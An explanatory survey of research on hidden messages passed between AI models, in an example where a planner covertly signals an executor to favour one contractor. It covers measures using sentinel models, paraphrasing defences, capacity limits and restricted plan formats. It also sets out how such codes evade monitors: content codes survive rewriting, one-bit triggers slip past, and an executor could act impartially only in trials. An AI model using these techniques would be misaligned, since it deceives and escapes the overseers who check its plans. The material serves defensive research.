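| Receiver | Sentinel | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four code words | Plain words | 52 points | about 4 points | 0.92 |
| Two code words | Plain words | 50 points | about 15 points | 0.70 |
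| Four code words | Two code words | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Two code words | Four code words | 50 points | 48 points | about 0.04 |

When the receiver and the sentinel were the same version, the gap was close to zero. The sentinel lacked two code words in both of the middle rows, yet the gaps were 0.70 and 0.29. Knowing half of the code probably helped it infer the rest. Counting the unknown words would have missed this, so the researchers measure what a sentinel can do instead of assuming it from what the sentinel knows.

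The loan task tested the opposite case, a slanted text that any reader could use. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write favourable summaries for Welsh applicants and unfavourable ones for English applicants. Unlike Gemini in the original experiment, Qwen did not discover this method by itself, so the researchers first rewarded it for slanting its tone. Using the summaries, the trained model and an untrained copy both decided correctly 88% of the time. The untrained copy had started from a lower score, so it gained more, and the normalised gap was −1. When the models were asked to name the applicant's nationality instead, the summary did not improve either one's accuracy.

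A gap of zero or below is correct here because the tone was not a private code. The original experiment developed something more private after much longer training, but Anwar and colleagues could not reach that stage because their training became unstable. The summaries still biased the decisions, however. If an archive plan's warm tone moved both the executor and the sentinel from 50% to 90%, the gap would be zero, but the company would still want to know about the effect, so it should look at the sentinel's gain as well as the gap.

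A further experiment, on loan summaries, is closer to the choices a planner has. The researchers trained a larger Qwen model to use six separate codes to signal to the reader whether to accept an applicant. Two of the codes used layout, two used wording and two used content, meaning what the summary said about the applicant. The sentinel had learned to make decisions from ordinary summaries. The receiver was right every time and the sentinel between 48% and 74% of the time, so all six codes produced gaps, ranging from 27 to 52 points. Finances alone gave the correct decision about 70% of the time, so a sound measurement should have shown a gap of about 30 points.

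Two of the gaps were well above 30 points, for different reasons. With one of the layout codes, the summaries were longer and more hesitant than those the sentinel had learned from, and it accepted nearly everyone. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, and much of the excess gap disappeared. With one of the content codes, rewriting did not help. Those summaries included invented concerns that misled the sentinel but that the receiver had learned to ignore, so the researchers regard the larger gap as real.

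### What changes the result

Whether a code is detected can depend on the choice of test. Anwar and colleagues took a model's solutions to school mathematics problems and disguised the words but not the numbers. They also added to some solutions a remark about being tested. With every word disguised, the gap was less than 1 point when the test was to find the answers, which the sentinel could still get from the numbers, but 45 points when the test was to say whether a solution contained the remark.

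The sentinel's ability matters just as much. On the same kind of problem, a fully readable solution raised a small sentinel's accuracy from 15% to 93% and a larger receiver's from 32% to 91%. The sentinel gained 19 points more than the receiver, a gap of −19, because it had more to learn from the open text. In a real audit, such a gain could cancel out the effect of a hidden signal on the gap. A weak sentinel can also cause a false alarm if it fails to follow an instruction that is clear to everyone else. Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is more likely to come from a code.

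In the coin task, the gap shrank as the researchers made two sentinels reason for longer before answering. The sentinels also worked out explicitly what the code words meant more often. However, their instructions told them to decode any code words, and an evaluator would have to think of giving that instruction. Anwar and colleagues then used the measure as a training goal for a paraphraser, which learned to put the code words back into plain language.

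A sentinel may also do badly because it refuses to try, and an evaluator who saw only the score could mistake the refusal for evidence of a strong code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and asked other models to recover a particular detail. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer, so the gap was larger than when GPT-4.1 was the sentinel. The researchers suspect that GPT-5's safety training discouraged it from handling text that looked encoded. They also think GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it is closely related to the model that wrote in the cipher.

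In most of these tests, one model was both sender and receiver, so it was reading its own text. Anwar and colleagues call the extension to separate models trivial. That is true of the formulas, but the experiments do not show how a separate planner and executor would score. An executor that misread the planner's code would gain less from the plan, so the gap would shrink even though the planner had hidden just as much.

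### Using the measure on a real plan

The comparison needs a suitable sentinel, which is hardest to find when the planner and executor are copies of one model. Another copy would presumably respond to any code they share, so the gap would be zero. An earlier version of the executor, from before it trained alongside the planner, would be a better choice if the developer has kept one. A model from another developer is less likely to respond to the code but more likely to interpret instructions differently. The company could check for such differences using plans it wrote itself, since any gap on those plans can't be due to a hidden signal from the planner.

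Anwar and colleagues state three conditions for using their method. The auditor must be able to intercept the text and show it to both readers, observe their responses without causing irreversible harm, and see the effect before the test ends. All three usually hold for models' written reasoning, which is the case the researchers had in mind.

A plan easily meets the first condition because it is a document, so the company can give the archive plan to the executor and the sentinel as often as it likes. If a plan was revised halfway through a job, the company must also provide the progress reports that led to the revision. A safe trial takes more work because the company can't hire real contractors a hundred times over. It would have to build a mock archive and invent contractors and their offers.

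The third condition is a problem because the close offers may arrive weeks after the move begins. A trial that ends when the last file has been copied would not detect the signal. The company could present two equal offers as soon as the executor has read the plan, but only if the company already suspects that the signal concerns contractors.

The larger difficulty is that the method requires the evaluator to guess the hidden aim. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tests, some hidden message passes all of them. The message only has to be irrelevant to every question on the list. If the company tests the choice of contractor, the deletion of files and the total cost, a signal about who receives copies of the archive could go undetected. The same proof implies that a message that passes is useless for everything the company tested, which limits the planner. Each added test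 can only reduce the number of messages that pass, so a company that tests first for the outcomes it most wants to avoid leaves the planner with less useful things to signal.

Anwar and colleagues also consider comparing everything the executor and sentinel do, without naming a target. This would suit a plan, because a trial of the archive move produces many decisions to compare. But models differ in style and habit as well as in knowledge, and even two equally good readers would differ sometimes by chance. With 100 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant even if nothing were wrong. The company could treat those as suspicions and test each one in new trials.

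A test can examine exactly the right decision and still miss a signal that depends on a later condition. Suppose the plan contains one hidden bit, and the executor combines it with a fact that will become known only next month, such as which of two depots opens first. If the bit and the fact match, the executor favours Hartwell, and otherwise it favours the rival. Until the fact is known, the bit doesn't help the executor identify the favoured contractor, so the gap between the executor and the sentinel is exactly zero. Afterwards, the executor can identify the contractor every time while the sentinel can only guess, so the gap is 50 points. Anwar and colleagues prove a general version of this result and recommend making the test as close to real use as possible.

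An executor's response to a signal may depend on whether it is in a trial. If it recognises the mock archive, it could choose impartially there and favour Hartwell later. Anwar and colleagues think their method is harder to cheat than most tests of behaviour, because a receiver that ignored the text would look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, it would have to do about as well as the sentinel, whose identity the auditor can keep secret. That argument is weaker for the archive plan, because the executor can carry out all ten steps as written and pick evenly between equal offers, as any sentinel without the code would. The method is more dependable when training has built the response into the executor, since such an executor may have no reason to behave differently in a trial.

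The company could avoid some of these problems by making the comparison during real jobs. Whenever two close offers arrived, it would show them to the sentinel, with the approved plan, and to a copy of the executor that had never seen the plan. It would record how their choices differed from the executor's. The executor would have no mock archive to recognise, and later conditions would arise naturally. However, the comparison would reveal a signal only after the executor had acted on it, which is tolerable for a slightly unfair contract but not for serious or irreversible harm. At one close decision a month, a single company would also need more than eight years to collect 100 such decisions, so the approach suits a provider that runs the same planner and executor for many customers.

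## Paraphrasing a plan before it is executed

Detecting a hidden signal takes many trials and a good guess about its purpose. A company can instead have a paraphraser rewrite every plan, whether or not anyone suspects one contains a signal.

The paraphraser rewords the plan and passes only its own version to the executor. In the archive plan, "Move the files overnight, when the network is quiet" might become "Run the transfer at night to avoid busy periods". Paraphrasing achieves nothing if the executor can also read the original, for example in a shared folder or a log.

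The company has to trust the paraphraser not to pass the message on. The usual proposal is to use a model weaker than the planner, in the hope that it can't recognise and reproduce the code. Roger and Greenblatt think a weaker model can still paraphrase well, because rewriting an answer is often easier than producing one. They also calculated that, at October 2023 prices, having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite GPT-4's output would add about 5% to the cost and 50% to the waiting time. The extra wait would hardly matter for an archive move that takes weeks.

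The paraphraser can rewrite the plan before or after the evaluator approves it. If it does so afterwards, the executor follows a text that nobody has approved or checked for paraphrasing mistakes. It is safer for the evaluator to read the rewritten plan, preferably beside the original so that missing or altered details stand out.

### The first measurement

Roger and Greenblatt wanted to know how much hidden information gets past a paraphraser. Their test had four steps:

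1. An encoder answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder, which has the question and the rewritten answer, tries to recover the bits.
4. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after rewriting.

Without the quality scores, either side could win trivially. An encoder could hide a lot of information in a useless answer, and a paraphraser could remove all of the hidden information by returning an empty text.

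The researchers built six encoding schemes themselves, using programs that could call language models as often as needed. Two schemes slightly changed token probabilities, as watermarks do. The other four instructed a model to work the message into its answer, for example through the opening sentence or an invented name. In one of these four, the model devised its own code. If the schemes were at least as good as anything a model could manage alone, the amount of information that survived paraphrasing would be an upper limit on what a model could get past the paraphraser.

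GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the answers, which usually came from the stronger GPT-4. Roger and Greenblatt either told it to keep all the information in the answer, or also showed it the question and told it to keep only what was relevant. If the archive plan contained a stray remark about one contractor's long history, a paraphraser told to keep everything would preserve it, while one told to keep only relevant information might leave it out.

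The questions were 256 general requests from AlpacaEval and 254 mathematics questions from AQUA-RAT. Many of the AlpacaEval requests are open-ended, which gives an encoder a lot of freedom, while answers to the mathematics questions follow a stricter structure. GPT-4 judged the answers, and an answer's score was how often GPT-4 preferred it to a reference answer from an older model. For the mathematics questions, GPT-4 judged only the explanation, because a paraphraser can easily copy a correct final result.

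Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits in an answer without noticeably reducing its quality. After paraphrasing, almost none carried more than 2 bits per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt express as a limit of about 3 bits per KB of text. Only the schemes that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through. The limit applies when the paraphraser knows the question and a separate check penalises answers that look suspicious.

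Paraphrasing barely reduced the quality of the mathematics answers, but it reduced the quality of the open-ended ones by 8%. The paraphraser, GPT-3.5 Turbo, might have done well on mathematics by ignoring GPT-4's explanations and solving the problems itself, so Roger and Greenblatt checked for this. In one comparison, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write new explanations with GPT-4's final results as hints. Its paraphrases scored higher than these new explanations and kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo's own work. A weaker model can therefore pass on ideas it would not have produced itself, which a company needs if its planner is more capable than its paraphraser.

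### What an average of a few bits means

To turn their results into bits, Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message. Suppose the message has *n* bits and arrives intact a fraction *f* of the time. Suppose also that, the rest of the time, the decoder gets one of the other 2^*n* − 1 possible messages at random. The capacity is then

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2^*n* − 1)/(1 − *f*))

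The first term is the length of the message. The other two are the uncertainty that remains after decoding, because the recovered message may be wrong. The formula gives *n* bits when the decoder recovers every message correctly. It gives zero when the decoder does no better than guessing, which for a 4-bit message means recovering it one time in sixteen.

For a 30-bit message that arrives intact a tenth of the time, the calculation is

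*C* = 30 − 0.33 − 27.14 ≈ 2.5 bits

One might have expected 3 bits, a tenth of 30. The missing half bit is the cost of not knowing which messages are genuine.

The formula counts a message with one wrong bit as a total loss, so it underestimates the capacity when messages arrive nearly intact. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates that give credit for partly correct messages, and their results changed little.

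In this example, the average is 2.5 bits per text, but nine texts in ten carry nothing useful and the tenth carries all 30 bits, enough to choose among a billion prepared instructions. The two schemes that got the most information past the paraphraser both used 30-bit messages. By the formula, a capacity of 2 bits with a 30-bit message means that the whole message arrives about one time in twelve.

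The difference matters to a company that fears a single harmful act. If the planner and executor set aside 10 of the 30 bits as a marker, the executor could ignore nearly all the scrambled messages and act on the rare one that arrives intact. A planner that repeats the same instruction in every plan would need about a dozen plans for it to arrive intact. The limit of 3 bits per KB is more reassuring about codes that have to work every time, such as one that signals a different choice of contractor for each job.

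### The limit applied to a plan

At 3 bits per KB, the 4 KB archive plan could carry 12 bits after paraphrasing. The estimates of its entropy ranged from about 300 to 2,500 bits, so paraphrasing would remove nearly all of its capacity to hide a message in its wording. Twelve bits are still enough to select one of 4,096 prepared instructions, and a trigger needs far fewer bits.

These 12 bits should not be added to the 19.5 bits in the plan's content choices, because the two may overlap. Some of what survived paraphrasing in the experiment was content, such as an invented name. But a faithful paraphraser would preserve all 19.5 bits, so a limit measured on chat answers can't be the maximum for plans.

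Roger and Greenblatt say it is unclear how far their result extends beyond the two datasets, and suggest that computer code and scientific papers might be harder to paraphrase. They expect little loss of quality in planning, because a good plan's value lies mostly in ideas that another model can restate, but they did not test this. Their judge also compared texts, which doesn't show whether a paraphrased plan would still work. A chat answer about exercise loses little if the paraphraser drops one of ten benefits, but an archive plan that loses one of its ten steps may fail.

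Newer models choose their words with less entropy, which leaves less room to hide messages, and newer paraphrasers can rewrite more skilfully, but planners have improved too. The hand-built schemes probably did better than a 2023 model could have done alone, because programs can follow long procedures exactly and share keys. Roger and Greenblatt warn that this may not hold for advanced models after long training, because they might find irregularities in language that people have not thought to use. They also worry that the best planner could become so much more capable than the best model too weak to use a code that paraphrasing by the weaker model would spoil the plan.

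Their test also assumes that developers choose and train the paraphraser after they finish training the planner, so the researchers left out schemes that exploit features specific to one paraphraser. If a company kept training its planner on the results of paraphrased plans, the paraphraser would come first, and training could favour whatever it happens to preserve.

### What the paraphraser has to leave alone

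*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003), a computer security paper, uses the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for the limit on what a rewriter may change. At this level of accuracy, a message is still good enough for the people using it, but a hidden message inside it does not survive. The rewriter can change anything except what the receiver needs.

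How well this works depends on how clearly the receiver's needs are defined. Nobody can say exactly which details of a photograph matter, so a warden adds noise but keeps it too faint for people to notice. Random noise would break internet traffic, which follows written rules, but those rules also specify what the receiving computer uses. If the computer ignores a field, the warden can set that field to zero in every message. Fisk and colleagues built a warden of this kind for a network firewall, and argue that well-defined rules give high assurance that it can completely eliminate certain hidden channels. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the aim as removing extraneous or ambiguous information while preserving the open communication.

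The archive plan's explanations are ordinary prose, which a paraphraser can alter freely. Its batch size and tool names are more like fields in internet traffic, except that there are no written rules for which values the executor could do without. Writing such rules is one way to make a plan easier to clean, and a step towards canonical forms, which allow only one way to write each plan.

Without rules, the paraphraser must determine what the executor needs. Roger and Greenblatt point out that it may not understand the plan well enough to identify what it can safely change, or it may be unable to produce a replacement. If the planner illustrates an abstract idea with an unusual example, a weak paraphraser may identify the example as suspicious but be unable to rebuild the explanation around a different one.

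In one of their test answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to combine two sentences into a story, and it set the story in a small town whose name was the hidden message. The paraphraser rewrote the story thoroughly but kept the town's name. The name looked innocent because stories often have invented places, so there was no good reason to change it. Plans also contain made-up names, such as the label of a temporary folder, and a later step may fail if the paraphraser changes the label in one place but not in another.

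A sender can also design a message to survive rewriting. Hopper and colleagues formally defined robustness against a censor who alters messages, and claimed that a scheme can be both secret and robust.

*A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) describes an advantage for the rewriter when the sender and receiver have no secret key, for example because they are using the hidden channel to exchange one. The number of errors the rewriter must introduce to stop their message grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. A text a hundred times as long therefore needs at most about ten times as many errors, so the share of the text the rewriter must change falls to about a tenth or less. This means that spreading a message across a longer plan makes it easier to destroy. A planner that tried to teach its executor a new code through a plan would face this disadvantage,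 but one that already shared a secret key with the executor would not.

### When the paraphraser can recognise some messages

Making the paraphraser more capable helps less than it might seem to, because the models that use the code may be equally capable. Suppose that a message has *n* bits, and that the models using it and the paraphraser each spot it with probability *q*, independently of one another. The message gets through when the first succeed and the paraphraser misses it, so the average that survives is about

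*nq*(1 − *q*)

| Chance of spotting the message | 30-bit message | 368-bit message |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 bits | 92 bits |
| 90% | 2.7 bits | 33 bits |
| 99% | 0.3 bits | 3.6 bits |

The second message is as long as the uncompressed instruction to pick Hartwell. Even when the executor and the paraphraser each spot it 90% of the time, it reaches the executor intact in 9% of plans. Roger and Greenblatt call this an imbalance between offence and defence, because a long enough message gets a lot of information through even if the paraphraser rarely misses a message.

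The estimate assumes that the paraphraser and the executor make unrelated mistakes. If the paraphraser misses only messages that the executor would also miss, no hidden message gets through. If the planner can predict what the paraphraser will miss, it can get messages through more often than estimated.

Roger and Greenblatt propose penalising text that looks hard to paraphrase, such as a strange name or an unusual example where a standard one would do. They tested a version of this by having GPT-3.5 Turbo score how suspicious each answer looked, and the check caught the most obvious uses of invented names. But when they let the encoder run the same check first and replace any answer that failed with an innocent one, the encoder still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser. These answers did not look suspicious and lost only a little quality.

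A planner that expects a check can therefore save its messages for plans where an odd name seems natural. In the archive example, the company could prevent this by naming the folders itself.

### Harder rewriting and its costs

Anwar and colleagues measured how much of a hidden signal a paraphraser removes when the signal is in the layout, wording or content of a text. They used the six codes they had taught a Qwen model in the loan task, where each summary contained a hidden signal to the reader about whether to accept the applicant. They paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each code in two ways. Under the milder instructions, the paraphraser had to keep every detail and standardise the style. Under the aggressive ones, it had to preserve the meaning but disrupt every possible hidden channel, including formatting, sentence structure and word choice. The reader then decided from the rewritten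 summary whether to accept the applicant. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

| What carried the signal | Correct before rewriting | After mild rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, code A | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Layout, code B | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, code A | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, code B | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Content, code A | 100% | 100% | 95% |
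| Content, code B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only one code. It mostly rearranged the original phrases and kept much of the layout and vocabulary. The aggressive paraphraser disrupted all the layout and wording codes but hardly affected the content codes, even though more than two-thirds of the word pairs in its output were new. Content codes carry the signal in the meaning of the text, so a paraphraser that preserves the meaning also preserves the signal. In one of these codes, the summaries interpreted the same facts about an applicant either favourably or unfavourably, and the paraphraser kept each interpretation while changing the words.

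The researchers planted these codes deliberately, and a code that developed in training might be less regular and easier to disrupt. But the code that Gemini developed on its own in the original loan experiment was a content code, because it depended on the tone of the summaries. Anwar and colleagues also cite a case in which training led a model to hide information in its choice of words and characters, which a paraphraser is more likely to disrupt. Similarly, Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that patterns in the content of written reasoning steps survive ordinary paraphrasing better than wording does, and that a paraphraser told which pattern to look for blocks much of that channel.

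In the archive plan, a paraphraser would probably remove a signal in the phrasing of step three. It would leave a signal in the order of the steps, because it isn't told to reorder them, and it might well leave a slightly warmer description of Hartwell's kind of work.

Aggressive rewriting also damaged the summaries. Anwar and colleagues used a model to compare 600 rewritten summaries from each paraphraser with their originals. By its assessment, the mild paraphraser preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. Some of the errors were serious. An exact sum became "more than" a round number, or disappeared. Twelve years of employment became a decade and a half. One summary presented an applicant's annual expenses as monthly, which made them twelve times as high.

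These errors made the reader more likely to accept applications. When the researchers rewrote ordinary summaries that contained no code, the reader's overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%. But its accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications it should have rejected, and rose from 71% to 74% on those it should have accepted. Vague wording had removed some of the bad news, so weak applicants looked better.

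A plan would be at least as sensitive to this kind of damage. If "keep the old copies for 90 days" became "keep the old copies for a few months", the executor would have to decide when to delete them, and a hidden signal elsewhere in the plan could influence that decision. An automatic check that every number, date and tool name in the original also appears in the rewrite would catch many such errors, but it would also preserve any signal hidden in those items.

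### Making the message readable

The paraphrasing described so far is meant to destroy the hidden message. Anwar and colleagues point out that a paraphraser can also make the message readable to both the executor and the sentinel.

The researchers trained a paraphraser, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, on the coin-flip task, in which a model had learned to write its reasoning with four code words. They rewarded the paraphraser for making the steganographic gap small and penalized it whenever its rewriting changed the receiver's answer, so it could not succeed by deleting the reasoning. The sentinel was the version of the coin-flip model that reasoned in plain words. For comparison, they trained a second paraphraser to keep the answers correct and unchanged, with no reward for closing the gap.

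Only the paraphraser rewarded for closing the gap made the reasoning much more useful to the sentinel. It kept the reasoning's value to the receiver, and the gap almost disappeared.

Exposing a hidden signal in a plan would be better than silently removing it. If the paraphraser turned the signal in the archive plan into the open instruction "favour Hartwell when offers are close", the evaluator would learn that the planner had tried to pass it to the executor. But the paraphraser learned to leave the receiver's behaviour unchanged, so an executor that received the rewritten plan would still favour Hartwell. The method therefore protects the company only if the evaluator reads the rewritten plan before approving it.

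It also requires more knowledge than a company is likely to have. The researchers had a receiver that certainly used a code, a sentinel that did not have the code, and a task in which the hidden words gave the answer. A company that has not thought of testing the choice of contractor has no equivalent task. A paraphraser that learns to read the code could also pass the message on, so the company would need some other reason to trust it.

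### Paraphrasing as a test

If a hidden message in a text's wording helps the reader, paraphrasing the text should make the reader perform worse. Researchers can therefore use a paraphraser to detect hidden messages as well as to remove them. Roger and Greenblatt thought it unlikely that the models of 2023 were hiding anything in the wording of their reasoning, because earlier experiments had found that the exact phrasing of a model's reasoning made little difference to its results in mathematics and logic.

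Fabien Roger developed the idea further in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025). Reasoning models write out their thoughts in a scratchpad before they answer, and he wanted to know whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet hid extra reasoning in the wording of its scratchpad. Paraphrasing the scratchpad while the model was still thinking would have distracted it. In an exploratory trial, asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

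He therefore used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output. He collected 10,000 scratchpads that had led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers, and had the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then took two copies of the base model, from before its reinforcement learning, and trained one on the original scratchpads and the other on the paraphrases. If the original wording had contained useful hidden reasoning, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The two copies were about equally accurate, which suggests that hidden reasoning in the wording did not contribute significantly to the model's mathematics.

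In control experiments, copies trained on empty scratchpads, or on scratchpads that just counted from 1 to 3,000, did badly, so the written reasoning provided more than extra time to compute. Even a harmless change can easily lower the scores, though. When the paraphraser worked on separate chunks of a scratchpad, its style became less consistent and the trained copies did worse, especially the smaller ones. Deleting a fifth of the words at random lowered the scores much more, and did so equally for the originals and the paraphrases.

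Anwar and colleagues report that Anthropic (2026) used this comparison in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, and that as of April 2026 no other leading developer had publicly reported an evaluation to rule out encoded reasoning. The blog post *Steganography and the Internal Monologue* describes, second-hand, a paraphrasing test of the later Claude Mythos Preview that also found no drop in performance.

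Anwar and colleagues argue that either outcome of the comparison can mislead. If the two copies do equally well, there may have been no code, the code may have survived the paraphrasing, or the base model may have failed to learn it from the examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code, damaged the open reasoning, or produced a style that is harder to learn.

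Roger acknowledged most of these problems and tried to limit them. He told the paraphraser to follow rules that standardised the text and to use common formatting, and he left some randomness in how it chose words. But the mild paraphraser in the loan experiment used instructions adapted from his, and five of the six codes at least partly survived it. Loan summaries offer more ways to slant the content than mathematics does, so his negative result is more convincing for mathematics than it would be for plans. Even in mathematics, the choice of which approach to try first could carry a message.

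Paraphrasing is also less effective when the paraphraser substitutes words consistently. If it always replaces one word with a second and another word with a third, the pattern remains, and a model that learns from thousands of paraphrases can learn the new version of the code. An executor that reads only one paraphrased plan can't learn the new version, so it looks for the original words and doesn't find them.

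This allows a simpler test for a planner and an executor. The company gives the executor the original archive plan in some mock jobs and a paraphrase in others, then compares how often the executor picks Hartwell when two offers are equal. If the rate falls from 90% with the original to 50% with the paraphrase, and is also 50% without any plan, then the original's wording or layout probably caused the preference. Damage to the plan is a less likely explanation here than in the distillation test, because a garbled step is unlikely to affect the choice between two contractors. The test also needs no sentinel, which helps when the planner and executor are copies of one model and a suitable sentinel is hard to find.

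If the rate stays at 90%, the company still has to look at the content. It can change one choice at a time, such as the order of two independent steps or the copying tool used, and rerun the mock job until a change makes the preference disappear.

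## Restricting the plan's format and the executor's discretion

A paraphraser has to guess which details of a plan the executor needs, so it leaves most of the planner's content choices unchanged. A company can avoid this guesswork by deciding beforehand what a plan may contain. It can also limit what the executor is free to decide, so that any signal that gets through has little to influence.

### One way to write each plan

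A canonical form allows only one way to write each plan. The planner fills in entries instead of writing prose. Each entry names an action from a fixed vocabulary, such as "copy", "scan" or "hire", followed by typed fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value. For example, a batch size must be a whole number, and a tool must come from a list. There is no field for comments. "Move the files overnight, 200 at a time" and all its paraphrases become the same entry.

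A converter then applies fixed rules to the remaining variation. It sorts steps that can go in any order, fills in default values and assigns the names of temporary folders. If two plans would make the executor do the same things but still look different after conversion, the form is not yet canonical, and the company has found a place where the planner could hide a message.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a similar converter for messages that AI agents send to the outside world. Its first stage strips out invisible characters and puts the fields of structured data in a fixed order. It runs on every message from the first day because it removes nothing a legitimate reader needs. Later stages that change the wording at first only record the changes they would make. The monitor did well in Metere's tests, but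 the paper is a company preprint, and the tests used fifteen purpose-built encoders.

Converting every plan to a canonical form is much safer than converting only the suspicious ones. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid messages in models' answers through the choice of synonyms, then had a program rewrite the answers by fixed rules. When the program rewrote every answer, it prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages. When a detector tuned to avoid false alarms chose which answers to rewrite, the program prevented full recovery of only one. A more sensitive detector gave better protection, but it also led the program to change 35 of 104 answers with no hidden message. Such changes are a real drawback for prose, but converting an innocent plan to a correct canonical form does it no harm.

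The rules have to be correct, however. *A Pattern-based Survey and Categorization of Network Covert Channel Techniques*, a 2014 survey of hidden channels in internet traffic, points out that a network can apply a rule blindly to all traffic only if the rule barely affects legitimate use, so blind rules can't eliminate every channel. Similarly, sorting a plan's steps is harmless only if their order doesn't matter.

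### Sorting the archive plan's steps

Putting the archive plan's five interchangeable steps in alphabetical order leaves one arrangement instead of 120, which removes 6.9 bits. But the converter has to know that the steps are interchangeable. If it relies on the planner for this, the planner can falsely claim that labelling has to wait for scanning. Four such claims are enough to fix the order of all five steps, so the planner can again choose any of the 120 arrangements.

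The converter should therefore derive the dependencies from the typed fields. For example, a step that reads a list of files has to come after the step that produces the list, so the planner does not need to specify their order.

Sorting also discards any order the planner chose for a good reason that the fields don't show. For example, the planner may have put scanning first because damaged files are easier to replace if found early. The company could let the planner request an order and give a reason, but the evaluator would then have to judge whether the reason was true. If the evaluator accepted most requests, the planner could send one bit by choosing whether to make a request.

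### Drawing lots between equal options

The archive plan also has three choices among four tools, worth 6 bits. Suppose the evaluator agrees that all four tools are equally good for a step. A trusted program can then draw one at random and enter it in the plan. Whatever payload *m* the planner wanted to send, the probability that the executor sees tool *t* is

*P*(*t* | *m*) = 1/4

The executor therefore learns nothing about the payload from the tool, and three draws remove all 6 bits. The company can do this without knowing the code or even suspecting that one exists.

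A random draw is a kind of noise. *Unified Description for Network Information Hiding Methods* (2015) distinguishes eliminating a hidden channel from limiting it with noise, which tends to damage the open message too. Here the noise does no damage because the evaluator has already judged the options to be equal.

The method fails if the planner controls which options are on the list. It can force the choice of a particular tool by listing only that one. Requiring four options helps, but the planner can still send a message. If eight tools are suitable, it can list either the first four or the last four. Even when the draw is fair, the executor can tell which half the drawn tool came from, so it receives one bit. In general, if there are *M* suitable options and the planner lists *k* of them, it can send up to log₂(*M*/*k*) bits despite the draw.

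A fixed rule would do worse than a draw here. If the company always took the first tool on the list in alphabetical order, the planner could get any of the first five tools chosen by leaving out the ones before it, which would let it send 2.3 bits. It is better for the company to compile the list itself from a catalogue of approved tools. A fixed rule then works as well as a draw and is easier to check afterwards.

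The executor must also see only the result of the draw, because the planner could hide a message in the list. The planner must not get a second draw. If it could look at the three tools, withdraw the plan on some pretext and submit it again, it would get any particular one of the 64 combinations after about 64 attempts on average.

The company loses the benefit of the planner's information about the tools. One of the tools may handle the archive's old file names better, and the evaluator may rate all four as equal only because it lacks this information. The draw would then pick the best tool a quarter of the time.

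### Default settings

The remaining 6.6 bits are in the two settings, each with ten acceptable values. If the company fixes both settings, for example by setting the batch size to 200 files, these bits disappear. This does not make the plan worse if the ten values are equally good, but a slow network might need smaller batches, so the company may want to allow exceptions.

Allowing rare exceptions to a default restores little capacity. Suppose honest planners depart from the default one time in twenty and then choose evenly among the other nine values. Each setting then has an entropy of about 0.45 bits, compared with 3.3 when the planner chooses freely. The two settings together would carry 0.9 bits per plan instead of 6.6.

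That figure applies to a planner that has to look ordinary over many plans, but a planner that signals only once can still use any exception the evaluator will accept. Metere's monitor, a possible supplement, keeps a running estimate of how much hidden information each destination may have received and delays or blocks suspicious messages once that estimate reaches a limit. A company could count each exception against a similar limit, which would prevent long messages but not a one-bit trigger.

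### What the planner can still choose

Sorting, draws and defaults remove all 19.5 bits counted earlier, but that count assumed the ten steps were fixed. The planner still decides which steps to propose. It might include or leave out a trial restoration of some files, a second check for copying errors and a weekly progress report. If the evaluator would accept any combination of these, the three choices carry 3 bits. The company could require or forbid each of these steps, but it would then be writing more of the plan itself.

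No format can block every signal. Metere notes that a sender can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The planner could convey more through when it submits its plan, unless the company holds all plans until a fixed hour. A trigger needs only one bit, so a canonical form protects much better against long messages than against triggers.

### Choosing from a short list

The most restricted planner can only choose from a short list of answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a question-answering AI system of this kind, a "low-bandwidth oracle", in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. In the extreme case, it can say only yes or no. They were considering a very intelligent system that might use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it, and they wanted to leave it no answer that could do this.

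In the archive example, the company could write 32 plans and let the planner choose one. The choice carries at most 5 bits, and the evaluator can study all 32 plans before the job begins.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider allowing any answer shorter than the shortest message that could be dangerous. This rule suits their problem, where the message itself has to persuade the person reading it, but it is a poor guide when the planner and executor share a code, because the shortest dangerous message might then be a single bit.

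Several short answers can also combine into a dangerous message. Suppose that people trust any answer of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe if people can check the first half before asking for the second. If people can check only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message. The same could happen with one oracle that optimizes for the combined effect of several answers, so Armstrong and O'Rourke insist on rewarding it only for its next answer. A company that approves a job as a series of small plans has the same reason to check the result of each plan before asking for the next.

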